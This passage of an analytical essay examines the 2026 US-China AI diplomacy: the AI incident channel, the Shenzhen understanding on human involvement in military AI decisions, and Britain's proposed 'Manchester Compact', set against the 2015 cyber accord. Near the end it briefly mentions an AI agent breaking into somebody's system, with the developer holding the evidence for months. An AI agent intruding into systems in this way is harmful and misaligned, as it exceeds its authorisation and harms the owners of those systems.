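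Talks resumed quickly in 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal left out controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

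Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a state visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. The seventh sets up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) likewise reported the military talks and the incident channel.

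The agreement came less than a week after the proposal, and one reason may be that there was so little to settle. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda for the dialogue, including comparing ways to test advanced models before release.

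Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne (2026). Voice of America found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its own account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

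A written text would have helped, because Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, then that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. If a general ordered an offensive and drones chose their own targets during it, that would satisfy only the second version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

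| | 2015 accord | 2026 understandings on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hacking for commercial gain | AI incidents; human involvement in military decisions |
| Written text | Both governments published one | For the incident channel, but not for the military agreement |
| American pressure | Sanctions threatened over the hacking itself | Chip restrictions, which stayed outside the proposal for the channel |
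| Who might notice a breach | Victims and security firms | Developers, for incidents; few outsiders, for military decisions |
| Follow-up | Talks between ministers and a hotline | An AI dialogue and a planned channel |

The resemblance between the two channels doesn't prove that the negotiators copied the earlier one, because Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. The difference in pressure matters more. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions by making a promise about hacking. In 2026 the United States tightened its chip restrictions the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent presented the military agreement as separate from the competition over AI. That separation made agreement easier, but it also meant that neither side made a concession it could withdraw if the other broke its word.

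### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants something broader. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
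- independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks;
- AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third go further than the UN's cyber norms, which include no independent checks. The first is a goal rather than a rule, and engineers don't yet know how to guarantee it. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders met in Miami in mid-December. Those details will matter more than the list, because "quickly" could mean a day or a month. Britain's cybersecurity bill would require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

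The G20 is a sensible place to try. It includes the United States and China, and in 2015 it endorsed both the UN's cyber norms and the rule against commercial hacking. But it endorsed the commercial rule after Washington and Beijing had agreed on it. Burnham would start with the G20 instead, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs both countries' support. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes that doubtful.

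Britain will also seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), though Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight. One reason to wait is that a developer could move its work to a country with weaker rules. But if every government waited, the agreement would begin with no national laws to support it.

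### Three expectations against the events

People who had followed cyber diplomacy could reasonably expect universal talks on AI to be slow. The UN took 17 years to get from Russia's first proposal to the cyber norms, and 28 to open a permanent forum. The Global Dialogue on AI opened much faster, holding its first meeting 22 months after it was agreed, partly because diplomats required so little of it. But the expectation was right about rules, which the Dialogue has not yet produced.

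Narrow deals have come faster, as the 2015 accord suggested they would. The incident channel took only days to agree. The Council of Europe, which had also produced the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain and the United States were among the first to sign, although the Paris Peace Forum considered support for the treaty limited so far. But small groups do not always make progress, as the falling support for the summit texts on military AI showed. The fastest deals have also been the vaguest, so their speed is little evidence of how long a demanding agreement would take.

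The third expectation, that enforcement would be weak, has proved correct for every agreement between the United States and China so far. None has a published penalty, and an outsider would find it much harder to check the military promise than to count stolen files.

AI rules differ from cyber norms most clearly in whom they have to restrain. The cyber norms were meant to restrain soldiers and spies, who were beyond the reach of other countries' regulators. Private companies build most advanced AI, and their own governments can fine them. The EU, California and New York already have laws that allow such fines. An international agreement with no penalties could therefore have some force if its members wrote its terms into national law. This would not help with military AI, because the government would be policing itself.

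Companies also have information that governments don't. The 2015 channel was for cases in which the victim of trade-secret theft discovered it and asked for help. When an AI agent breaks into somebody's system, the developer may hold the evidence for months without looking at it, as Anthropic did. The US and Chinese governments can't use a hotline to warn each other about incidents they don't know about, so the new channel will depend on how closely companies watch their models and how soon they report what they find.

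The talks have also moved beyond the Paris Peace Forum's forecast that governments would find it easier to discuss use than innovation. The military agreement fits that forecast, but Bessent's plan to compare tests before release and Burnham's demand that independent experts check developers do not. Cyber diplomats rarely discussed how companies should build software, because their main concern was states using it as a weapon. With AI, governments have started to worry about the product itself, though so far they have only agreed to talk about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
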